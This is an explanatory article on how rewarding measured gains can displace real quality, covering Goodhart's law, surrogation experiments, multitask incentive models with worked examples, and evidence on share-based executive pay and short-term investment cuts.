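# Metric-driven incentives: how rewarding measured gains can displace real quality

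## What does it mean to reward a measure instead of the outcome?

A metric-driven incentive ties pay, funding or standing to a number. Boards pay executives partly in shares so that an executive's wealth follows the share price. Education ministries reward schools for test results, and customers and investors favour AI developers whose models score well on published tests. The people offering the reward care about the number only because it stands in for something harder to observe, such as lasting company value or what pupils have learned. The number sometimes rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure.

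Economists call the party that sets the reward the principal and the party that works to earn it the agent. The outcome is what the principal wants. The measure is the number used in place of the outcome to determine the reward. A target is a set level of the measure that earns a reward or avoids a penalty.

### A help desk paid by the ticket

A company's IT help desk, for example, exists to get staff back to work quickly after a fault. That is the outcome, the company is the principal, and each technician is an agent. The working time a technician saves is hard to observe, but the desk's software counts closed tickets (logged requests for help), so the company pays technicians $2 for each ticket they close. If it also paid $50 extra for any shift with 40 closures, 40 would be a target.

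Suppose a technician works an eight-hour shift. Resetting a forgotten password takes ten minutes and saves one employee half an hour. Repairing a failed server takes two hours and saves ten employees an hour each. The queue holds more of both than one person can clear. A technician who splits the shift evenly resets 24 passwords and repairs two servers, which closes 26 tickets, earns a $52 bonus and saves 32 working hours. A technician who only resets passwords closes 48 tickets and earns $96, but saves 24 hours. The measure, tickets closed, is 85% higher, while the outcome, working hours saved, is a quarter lower. The technician has a reason to choose passwords because an hour of resetting them earns $12, while an hour of server repair earns $1.

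Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, an article for management accountants, describes technicians who picked out the easy tickets once their employer judged them on closures per shift, while harder problems sometimes waited for weeks. The count was a reasonable choice because, before any money depended on it, a technician with more closures probably was the quicker worker, and the figure cost nothing to collect.

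### Four ways for the number to rise alone

The technician who takes only password tickets is misallocating effort, not cheating. Every ticket is real and every fix works, but the technician has moved effort from work the bonus barely pays for to work it pays for well. Economists have a formal model of divided effort that predicts when this will happen. Strategic Finance gives a medical example. American employers often score doctors' productivity in relative value units, which are points assigned to each procedure. Routine visits earn few points, so doctors have a reason to cut back on them in favour of costlier procedures.

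Gaming is action that raises the measure without improving the outcome. A technician might invent tickets, log one fault as three, or close a ticket before repairing the fault and let the caller open another. Gaming can be hard to distinguish from misallocation, and one measure can cause both. Strategic Finance describes a software company that judged its programmers by how many lines of code they wrote. This gave them an incentive to write long code even when it was slow or faulty, which is gaming. They also stopped helping one another because helping added no lines to their own counts, which is misallocation.

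Selective reporting can raise the reported figure without any change in the work. Suppose the desk closed 1,180, 1,210, 1,340 and 1,190 tickets in four successive weeks, an average of 1,230. A manager who can choose which week head office sees will send the 1,340, which is 9% above the average. The manager can also choose among different ways of counting. The gain grows with the number of readings and how much they vary, so a noisy measure that is easy to repeat is especially open to selective reporting.

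In surrogation, people come to believe that a measure is the thing it represents. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term in *Lost in Translation* to describe managers who act as though this were true. A technician who began closing many tickets for the money, for example, may come to think that doing so is good service. If the bonus ends, a technician who neglected servers to earn it should go back to repairing them, but one who has surrogated may continue to neglect them.

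### Experiments on surrogation

Choi and colleagues started from the psychological theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the swap. Asked whether customers are content, for example, a manager might answer with the survey score. In two experiments, the researchers tied managers' pay either to a single measure of the firm's strategy or to several measures of it. Surrogation was stronger with the single measure. Participants also kept favouring the measure after the bonus had gone, and even when doing so cost them money, which greed alone would not explain.

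A later experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, published in 2019, examined the same contrast between acting for a reward and believing in the measure. It used chess because the game has both a crude measure of who is ahead and a good one. Material count adds up the pieces each side has left, while engine score, a computer's assessment, also accounts for where the pieces stand. According to Strategic Finance, experienced players acted as employees or bosses. In each of three phases, employees studied ten boards, saw the material count for each, and bet on whether white or black would win. They bet for themselves in the first and last phases and for a boss in the second. The boss used the bets and the material count to split a bonus among four employees, without seeing the boards or the results.

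Bentley then compared bets on boards that were equally lopsided for different reasons. One board had an engine score of 4.34 and a material count of 4. Another had an engine score of 4.36 but a material count of 0, because the whole advantage was in position. A good player should bet about the same on both. The player's bias towards the crude measure is the average bet on boards with a material advantage minus the average bet on boards with a positional one.

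All employees wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only half knew that the boss would read them. Among those whose boss would not, the bias grew once the boss was judging them and persisted after the boss left, when it could only reduce their own winnings. Among those whose boss would read the explanations, betting hardly changed. The persistence is the evidence for surrogation, though a betting habit carried over for ten more boards would look much the same. The effect was also larger in people with a strong preference for consistency, which favours a change of belief over habit, because such people might be expected to bring their opinions into line with what they had just been doing.

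Some studies of surrogation do not separate belief from self-interest. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online participants to manage a fictional city's water plant and choose among nine treatment options that traded water quality for lower costs. Half received fixed pay and half received 20% of the savings. On the nine-step scale, the bonus group chose 6.98 on average, against 4.56 for the fixed-pay group. But the bonus paid participants directly for worse water, so even a person who fully understood the loss of quality would have made the same choice. Whether the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

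People may substitute a measure for the outcome even when their pay doesn't depend on it. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure was enough, and its results supported the idea that substituting the measure takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. *Does counting change what counts?* (2024) found, across 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, that numbers biased decisions when only some aspects of a choice were quantified. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen extends the idea to private life, where people with rich and subtle aims let step counts or social-media likes take over their reasoning without being paid to.

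However, Choi, Hecht and Tayler later found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not reduce surrogation.

Surrogation is harder to diagnose outside the laboratory. In a 2019 article in the NZ Herald, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler use it to explain why employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The bank's strategy was to build long-term customer relationships, which it measured by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Harris and Tayler argue that the bank came to mistake this measure for the strategy, though they acknowledge that the incentive system is the more widely accepted explanation. Employees who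 secretly opened accounts presumably knew that the customers gained nothing, which suggests gaming rather than surrogation. Surrogation is more plausible among senior managers, who saw sales totals and may have mistaken them for customer loyalty.

### What Goodhart, Kerr, Campbell and Strathern claimed

Most discussions of the subject cite at least one of four older texts, often as if they were interchangeable. The texts come from different fields and make different claims.

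British data from the 1960s showed a fairly steady relationship between interest rates, incomes and the quantity of money, which seemed to give the Bank of England a way to steer money growth. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, drew a general lesson in his 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, writing that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This claim is about correlations, and it can hold even when nobody is paid a bonus or cheats. Ticket counts were correlated with good service while technicians took calls as they came, but that behaviour changed once the company paid by the ticket.

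In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, published in the same year, the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that people find out what earns a reward and do that, often neglecting everything else. An employer who hopes for one behaviour and rewards another should therefore blame the reward system. For example, society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities promote them mainly for research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations, including those Kerr had criticised, frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A help desk that needs both speed and care might sensibly pay for speed and rely on professional pride for care, provided that the pride is strong enough to keep staff careful when they are paid for speed.

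The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's 1976 paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Campbell's example was the school achievement test. Such tests "may well be valuable indicators" when teaching aims at general competence, but when the scores become the goal, they become less informative and distort the teaching.

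People now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted the sentence from Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability, for a 1997 article on audit in British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another, so it becomes less informative even if students have learned more.

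None of the four claimed that every measure fails. Goodhart described a tendency, Campbell described a risk that grows as a measure is used more, and Kerr criticised particular rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour. Strathern's sentence sounds the most absolute, but it leaves open whether the outcome gets better or worse. The historian Jerry Muller, a prominent recent critic, takes a similar position. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes his view that the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation". Evidence is needed to determine how much damage a given reward does, and under what conditions.

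### Share prices and benchmark scores

A company's shareholders are the principal, and the share price is a measure of the lasting company value they want. Boards tie executives' pay to that price by granting them shares or options. Suppose a board grants an executive 10,000 shares when the price is $50. The executive cannot sell them until they vest, or become the executive's own, typically after some years in the job. The shares are worth $700,000 if the price at vesting is $70, and $400,000 if it is $40. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Options to buy 10,000 shares at $50 bring a gain of $200,000 if the price is $70. If the price is $40, exercising them would bring no gain, and a further fall would not change that. Shares therefore expose the executive to losses as well as gains, while options reward only a rise.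 Many technology companies also pay ordinary employees this way.

In AI the usual measure is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems with automatic tests that a correct solution must pass. The score is often the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Because every model faces the same tasks, developers and buyers can compare models without trying each one at length. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Some leaderboards use benchmark scores, and others use votes by users who compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The outcome buyers want is software that does their own work well, but benchmarks rarely include that work. A high rank can still reward a developer indirectly, by attracting customers and investors.

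## Why does paying for one measure pull effort away from everything else?

Economists used to model performance pay as though every job were a single task. The employer only had to get the worker to work harder at it, so it made sense to tie some pay to almost any informative measure. These models didn't explain why many employees earn a fixed wage even where the employer has good figures on part of what they do. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) offered an explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by giving the worker more than one task. A bonus then makes the worker work more, but it also shifts effort towards whatever the bonus covers.

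Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the tests. A model with one task can't capture the critics' objection because it includes no other task to neglect.

### The multitask model

In a simple version of the model, an agent spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ hours on another.

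1. The agent bears a private cost of effort, C(T), which depends only on the total, T = t₁ + t₂. An hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, and beyond some point each further hour is more tiring than the last.
2. The principal receives a value, B(t₁, t₂), but cannot base pay on it because nobody can measure it well enough.
3. For each task the principal sees a signal, x, equal to the hours worked plus random noise. The noise has variance σ², which is larger for tasks that are harder to measure and infinite for a task that nobody can measure at all.
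4. The wage is a salary plus α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where α₁ and α₂ are bonus rates.
5. The agent dislikes risk, and values an uncertain wage at its average minus ½r times its variance, where r is the agent's risk aversion. A bonus at rate α on one noisy signal therefore imposes a risk cost of ½rα²σ².

The principal chooses the bonus rates that maximize value minus the costs of effort and risk. The principal ultimately bears both costs, because an agent who was not compensated for them would work elsewhere. The salary only determines how the principal and agent split what is left.

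When there is only one task, risk is the only reason to set the bonus below the full value of extra effort. If each unit of effort is worth $1, the best bonus rate is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure, and c″ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort rises. With no noise, the rate is 1 and the agent keeps the full value of each extra unit. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the rate falls to a half.

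In a 1987 paper, Holmström and Milgrom showed that the straight-line wage is the best available contract when the agent can watch results come in and adjust. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, notes that the proof needs quite strong assumptions. A bonus for reaching a set number gives a salesperson a reason to shift sales from one month to the next, while a constant rate rewards every sale equally.

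An agent with two tasks finds an hour of work equally demanding on either, so if the pay differs at all, the agent spends every hour on the better-paid task. A principal who wants both tasks done must therefore pay the same rate for each. If nobody can measure the second task, its rate is zero, so the rate on the first must also be zero, however accurately the principal can measure it.

### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

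Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker may get some pleasure from work, up to a limit, and needs an incentive only to go beyond it. Up to that limit, the worker doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to divide them as the employer wishes. Under this assumption, an employer can get work done without paying a bonus.

Suppose an agent on a fixed wage willingly works 10 hours, and working a total of T hours costs the agent (T − 10)²/2. The value to the principal, in dollars, is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The principal asks for an even split, so the agent works 5 hours on each task, and the value is 5 × 5 = $25.

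Now the principal adds a bonus of $1 for each hour on task one, the only measured task. At T hours, one more hour costs the agent about T − 10 dollars, so the agent stops at 11 hours, when T − 10 = 1. The agent spends all 11 hours on task one, because any hour spent on task two would lose the $1 bonus. The agent works 10% longer and the measure rises from 5 to 11, but the value is 11 × 0 = $0.

A smaller bonus hardly helps. At one cent an hour, the agent works 10.01 hours, still all on task one, and the value is still zero. When the tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent, any difference between the two rates is enough to cause this damage.

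If the principal could measure both tasks exactly, the best policy would be a bonus of $10 an hour on each. The agent would work 20 hours and would accept an even split, since both tasks pay the same. The work would be worth $100 and the effort would cost $50, leaving $50. That is twice what the principal gets from the fixed wage, which is the best policy when one of the two tasks can't be measured.

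The collapse to zero also depends on the second task being essential. If the value were the sum of the hours instead of their product, the fixed wage would yield $10. The $1 bonus would yield $11 at an effort cost of 50 cents, a net gain despite the neglect of task two. A bonus therefore does more damage when the principal has a greater need for the work it leaves out.

Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely include a bonus for finishing on time in remodelling contracts, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder offered such a bonus would skimp on courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which matter a great deal to homeowners but are nearly impossible to measure. Buyers of commercial buildings do use these bonuses, which Holmström and Milgrom attribute to commercial work being more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check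 its quality. They prove that a fixed wage is best for the homeowner even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

### Weak bonuses that protect other work

Most pairs of tasks compete less completely. An extra hour on the measured task might displace half an hour of the other, with the rest coming out of the agent's leisure. If the measure of task one is exact, nobody can measure task two, and the agent does some of task two unpaid, the best bonus rate on task one is

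α₁ = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on each task and k is the number of hours of task two that an extra hour on task one displaces. The principal should pay for what the hour adds, less what it drives out.

Suppose an extra hour of teaching basic skills, the measured task, is worth $10, as is an extra hour of teaching pupils to think, and k is ½. The best bonus is 10 − 5 = $5 an hour. If teaching pupils to think is worth $30 an hour instead, the best bonus is 10 − 15 = −$5, and the principal would do better to discourage teaching basic skills even though it is useful in itself. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think, k is negative. At k = −½, with both worth $10 again, the best bonus is 10 + 5 = $15, more than the measured work is worth on its own. Noise in the measure brings all these bonuses closer to zero.

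Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains why it always helps to weaken an incentive somewhat when tasks compete for effort. A salesperson might earn a commission equal to the full value of each sale but also affect the firm's reputation, which is much harder to measure. If the firm cuts the commission slightly, it loses almost nothing on sales, because the last bit of selling effort was barely worth making. It gains on reputation, because the salesperson now gives up less commission by spending time on it.

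Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory recommends. Studies of the American electronics industry in the 1980s found that the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Holmström and Milgrom report a similar contrast in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. These patterns fit the theory, but other explanations could fit them too. Holmström and Milgrom themselves offer two explanations of the electronics result, one based on who owns customers' goodwill and one on the employer's power to forbid other work.

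The displacement is easier to see when a single organisation changes what it rewards. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) cites research on the University of Rochester's business school, which changed how it evaluated and rewarded professors in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much the school valued each.

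### Changing the job instead of the bonus

If two tasks compete for one person's time, an employer can give them to two people. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer who can regroup tasks freely should put the easily measured ones in one job with strong bonuses and the rest in another with weak bonuses, even if the two workers are identical. The job with the hard-to-measure tasks should also be less strenuous.

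The IT help desk could apply this by paying one technician per ticket to reset passwords and another a salary to repair servers. In a shift, the first would save 24 working hours and the second 40. Two technicians who each split the shift evenly between the two tasks would save the same total of 64 hours, but with separate jobs, neither has a reason to abandon the servers for passwords.

Many tasks cannot be separated in this way. A technician who repairs a server quickly may also repair it badly, and an employer cannot assign the speed to one person and the care to another. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to regroup work. They also conclude that one person should be responsible for each task, because when two people earn a bonus for the same task, both bear its risk. Corts (2007) qualifies this, finding that teams with shared accountability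 work better when the multitask problem is severe or workers can easily bear the added risk.

An employer can also restrict activities that compete with the job. A rule against personal calls makes work more attractive by removing an alternative, and it doesn't require measuring the work. The theory therefore predicts stricter rules where pay depends less on results, and Holmström argues that much of the bureaucracy people dislike serves this purpose. A salesperson on full commission needs few such rules because they already lose money when they spend time on private business.

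### When the measure rewards worthless effort

A bonus can also encourage gaming. George Baker's 1992 article, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies agents who know more than the principal about when effort will be effective. They can work hardest when effort raises the measure most, even if it does little for the outcome. The best bonus is weaker when effort's effects on the measure and the outcome move together less closely. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes any measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk.

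Suppose the agent takes two actions in amounts a₁ and a₂, and each unit of action i adds fᵢ to the value and gᵢ to the measure. In vector notation, the value is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure is g·a plus noise with variance σ². The agent's cost is |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, and the principal pays a salary plus b times the measure.

An extra unit of the first action earns the agent bg₁ and costs a₁, so the agent chooses a₁ = bg₁, and likewise a₂ = bg₂. The vector f has dropped out. The bonus rate determines how hard the agent works, and the measure alone determines at what. The value, less the costs of effort and risk, is then

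b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½rb²σ²

As b rises, this stops growing when f·g − b|g|² − brσ² = 0. The best bonus rate is therefore

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

Let f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), with no noise. The first action is real work, and the second is pure gaming that raises the measure twice as fast as real work does. Then f·g = 1 and |g|² = 5, so the best rate is 1/5, or 0.2. Net value in the table is the value minus the cost of effort. The bonus cancels out because it is a transfer between the two parties.

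| Bonus rate | Real work | Gaming | Measure | Value | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| No bonus, effort directed by the principal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bonus rate of 1 would be ideal if the measure recorded only real work. Here it produces the highest measure and the worst result, and any rate above 0.4 is worse than no bonus. Even the best rate yields only a fifth of the 0.5 that the principal could get by directing the agent's effort. A principal who saw only the measure would also misjudge the value, since a measure of 1 corresponds to a value of 0.2 in one row and 1 in another.

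The loss depends on the angle between f and g. If they point in the same direction, the agent divides effort in the right proportions, and a suitable bonus rate corrects any difference in scale. If they are at right angles, the bonus produces nothing useful. With no noise, the best bonus achieves a share of the attainable net value equal to the square of the cosine of the angle. In the example, the angle is about 63 degrees, so the share is 0.2. Noise lowers the best rate further. If rσ² were 5, the rate would fall to 0.1 and the net value to 0.05.

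A bonus measure should be judged by the actions it encourages rather than by its correlation with the outcome. Gibbons uses Baker's model to show this, with the example of a division's accounting profit and the firm's share price. The two may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But profit reflects only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on it has no reason to take long-run ones.

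Holmström applies the same model to Wells Fargo, treating the opening of unauthorised accounts as the second action. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more through the damage to its reputation.

Baker's formula leaves out the competition for time that produces Holmström and Milgrom's result, because it assumes that doing more of one task does not make the other harder. Suppose both tasks are useful but the measure covers only the first, so that f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The best bonus rate is then 1, the same as if the second task did not exist. The agent neglects the second task with or without the bonus, so weakening the bonus would not help. A weak bonus therefore makes sense only if a strong one would encourage gaming or displace useful work that the agent would otherwise do.

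Under the formula, the principal can also cut the salary, even below zero, to recover what the agent gains from the bonus. Thiele studies agents who cannot pay the principal and finds that the best rate is half of Baker's, or 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the example.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Neither worked case depends on risk aversion or noise. A measure that omits essential work distorts effort even when the agent is indifferent to risk. The distortion therefore doesn't depend on the predicted trade-off between risk and incentives, which has done poorly in empirical tests. If risk holds bonuses down, they should be weaker where results are more uncertain. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) surveyed studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees and did not find this pattern.

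Intrinsic motivation matters much more. The fixed wage in the first case yields $25 only because the agent willingly works 10 hours. An agent who would do nothing unpaid would produce nothing on a fixed wage, and the principal would have no unpaid work to protect. In the second case, if scruples made gaming four times as burdensome to the agent as real work, the agent would do a quarter as much of it at any given rate. The best rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and net value from 0.1 to 0.25, so whether a bonus is safe or harmful can depend on the workforce.

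Both models also cover a single contract, while most employment continues for years. Over time, a firm can reward work that everyone recognises but no court could verify. Gibbons cites Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for paying by the piece, where about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A firm will keep its promise to pay such a bonus only while it values its reputation for doing so. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that a better objective measure can weaken the promise, because a firm that breaks its word can still do well with the formal bonus alone. In other circumstances, the better measure makes the relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more reason to keep its word.

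In long employment relationships, the distortion can also return after the bonus is removed. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers with no test bonus may still teach to the test if good scores mark them as talented and lead to a raise or a better class. Holmström argues more generally that people want to impress their superiors, and that visible results impress them more. A fixed wage therefore removes the incentive to chase a number only if promotions do not depend on that number.

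The remaining assumption is that the agent doesn't care about the outcome for its own sake. If principal and agent want exactly the same thing, Holmström and Milgrom's model needs no bonus. But in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) argue that a board can do better with a manager whose aims differ from its own than with one who shares them. In their model, a manager divides a company's resources between profit, which is easy to measure, and social or environmental impact, which is not, and knows more than the board about how productive each would be. A strong profit bonus makes the manager act on that knowledge, but also draws too much money towards profit. A manager who cares more about impact than the board does will offset that effect, so the board can offer the strong bonus. Boettger and Greer's suggestion that an employer might pay for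 one goal and rely on professional pride for another has a similar logic.

Past a certain point, the manager's bias destroys more value than it protects, and a board that could observe everything would want no bias. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole had earlier made the opposite prediction about pay, that people who care more about the unmeasured task choose weaker bonuses because strong ones would draw them away from work they value. Chaigneau and colleagues note that companies professing a purpose beyond profit still tie most executive pay to the share price. Their model can explain this as a counterweight to managers who believe in the purpose, but companies that professed a purpose insincerely would pay their executives the same way.

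## Does pay tied to the share price lead executives to sacrifice long-term value?

The share price seems a better basis for executives' pay than annual profit because it reflects the profits investors expect in later years. If investors predict those profits well, an executive who owns shares gains from a good ten-year project as soon as investors learn of it.

Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy made the best-known case for share-based pay in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990). They estimated that for every $1,000 an American company's shareholders gained or lost, its chief executive gained or lost only $3.25. A chief executive who wasted $10 million of company money on a lavish headquarters would lose about $32,500, and might think the building was worth it. Jensen and Murphy wanted boards to worry less about how much they paid and more about how closely pay followed the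 company's value. Over the next decade, American boards granted far more shares and options.

### Why a rational stock market may not prevent short-sighted cuts

Suppose a company cancels a $10 million research project that would have brought in future profits worth $15 million today. This year's profit rises by $10 million, but the company is worth $5 million less. If investors understand this, the share price falls, and an executive who holds shares loses money by making the cut. On this argument, share-based pay should discourage short-termism, the sacrifice of long-term value for better results now.

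In Jeremy Stein's model in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), managers sacrifice value to raise current earnings even though investors are rational and are not fooled on average. Managers do this because investors see the earnings but not everything the manager did to produce them. A company publishes its total research budget, for example, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a cancelled project was promising, or whether the sales staff gave discounts to bring January's orders into December.

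A simplified version of the model has four parts.

1. The manager can raise this year's earnings by b, in millions of dollars, at the expense of later years. The company later loses b + kb²/2, so the net damage is kb²/2. It grows faster than b because the manager uses the cheapest methods first.
2. Investors cannot observe b. They guess an amount, b̂, and subtract it from the earnings the company reports.
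3. Investors expect part of any remaining surprise to recur, so each extra $1 million of earnings adds λ million to the company's market value.
4. The manager will sell a fraction s of their shares now and keep the rest until the damage shows.

For each 1% of the company that the manager owns, the manager's gain is 1% of

sλ(b − b̂) − (1 − s)kb²/2

The manager raises b until another dollar of inflated earnings adds as much to the shares on sale as it takes from the others. That happens at

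b* = sλ / ((1 − s)k)

Investors' guess does not affect b*, because the manager cannot change what investors already believe.

Let s be 0.1, λ be 9 and k be 0.1. The manager then inflates earnings by $10 million, which does $5 million of damage to the company. Investors guess the $10 million correctly and subtract it, so the inflation does not raise the price. But if the manager stopped, investors would still subtract $10 million and undervalue the company by $90 million. A manager who owned 1% of the company would lose $90,000 on the shares they sold and save only $45,000 on the ones they kept. Shareholders would be better off if the manager could make a believable promise not to inflate earnings, but investors have no way to check whether the manager keeps it.

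b* depends on s, the fraction of the holding that the manager is about to sell, and not on the size of the holding. If s falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the inflation falls to about $4.7 million and the damage to about $1.1 million. A chief executive with a large holding and no plans to sell therefore has little reason to inflate earnings, while one who is about to sell much of a smaller holding has a strong reason to do so.

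### What finance executives said they would do

In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what they would do if their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this reduced the company's value somewhat. In answer to a separate question, 78% said they would give up some value for smoother earnings, though most would give up only a little. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) cites the 78% as the share of executives who would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets.

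Executives had little to gain by admitting this, which makes their answers more believable. Still, they were describing what they would do, and the survey did not test whether share-based pay was the reason. They also worried about analysts' expectations and their own careers, and would still have those worries on a fixed salary.

### Using vesting dates to isolate cause

To test Stein's prediction, researchers need to know how much an executive would gain from a short-term rise in the share price. Total shareholdings are a poor measure of this. Suppose two chief executives each own $20 million of shares, and the first plans to sell $5 million of them this quarter while the second plans to sell none for five years. A temporary 10% rise in the price would earn the first an extra $500,000 and the second nothing.

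Actual share sales are also misleading because a chief executive who privately learns that demand is about to fall may both sell shares and cut investment. The sale and the cut would then occur together even if the wish to sell did not influence the cut.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen instead used the value of shares and options due to vest in each quarter. Boards mostly fix the schedule when they make a grant, and most grants take three to five years to vest in full. The amount vesting in a given quarter therefore depends largely on decisions made years earlier, and should have little to do with the company's current prospects. It does affect share sales, because many executives sell when their shares vest, to spread their risk or pay the tax due. They also know the vesting date in advance, so they have time to act before it.

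Since 2006, American companies have had to disclose enough about individual equity grants for the researchers to estimate vesting dates by quarter. They compared quarters within the same company, adjusting for its investment opportunities, its ability to pay for investment, and the chief executive's age, time in the job and other pay. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annualized growth in investment (research and development plus net capital spending) was lower by 0.2% of total assets. The difference equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $2 million a year for a company with assets of $1 billion.

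Other changes in the same quarters would help an executive who wanted to sell shares. Analysts raised their earnings forecasts, and companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, though no more likely to issue pessimistic guidance. Chief executives concentrated their sales in a short period just after the good news. Companies also became more likely to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly, but not by a wide margin. Executives would produce this pattern if they saved just enough to support the share price without risking a disappointment.

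However, the sums at stake for the executives look small. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with $140,000 of extra share sales in the quarter, 16% above the average. A 5% higher price would add only $7,000 to the proceeds of those extra sales, a weak incentive to cancel a project. A few executives may have sold far more, and their gains would be correspondingly larger.

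### Were the cuts harmful?

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen considered two explanations in which vesting does not cause harm. One is that boards schedule shares to vest when they expect the company to have fewer good projects. To do this, a board would have to predict the right quarter several years ahead. The result held when the researchers counted only grants made at least two years earlier. It also held when they excluded grants that, like Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk, vest only if the company meets a performance goal.

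The other explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that chief executives may tend to spend too much on expansion, and concern for the share price might lead them to cancel wasteful projects. The researchers found no improvement in operating costs or sales growth, so the cuts do not seem to have been part of a wider drive for efficiency. But an executive could cancel one bad project without changing anything else.

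The link between vesting and investment was generally weaker in companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. This is consistent with executives sacrificing long-term value, because such shareholders should be better at spotting a harmful cut. It could also mean that closely monitored companies have less waste to cut. The link was also weaker for younger chief executives, which is easier to explain if the cuts were harmful, because younger executives have more of their careers at stake if the company later suffers. None of these tests directly measures what the abandoned projects were worth.

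Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner (2016) studied FAS 123R, an accounting rule that required American companies to count the value of employees' options as an expense. Some companies made unvested options exercisable early so that the expense would not reduce their reported profits under the new rule. Their executives could then cash in options sooner than they had expected, and investment fell. Because companies chose whether to speed up vesting, those that did may have differed from those that did not. Ladika and Sautner therefore compared companies that faced the rule earlier with companies that faced it later. The timing depended on when a company's financial year ended, which has little to do with its investment prospects.

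This was a single event in unusual circumstances, while Edmans, Fang and Lewellen studied ordinary vesting over several years. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that the timing of share-based pay affects investment, but it doesn't establish whether shareholders are worse off as a result.

### Buybacks, acquisitions and later returns

To find out, *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) examined two kinds of decisions whose results are easier to judge. These were buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, and acquisitions of other companies. The study covered 6,122 American companies from 2006 to 2015 and again measured incentives by the value of equity due to vest.

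Later returns can show that a buyback was a bad investment by the company in itself, even if the buyback did not cause those returns. If the company pays $20 for shares that are worth $15 two years later, it has overpaid, and the shareholders who kept their shares bear the loss. An acquisition is often the largest decision a company makes, so it probably accounts for a good part of the later change in the share price.

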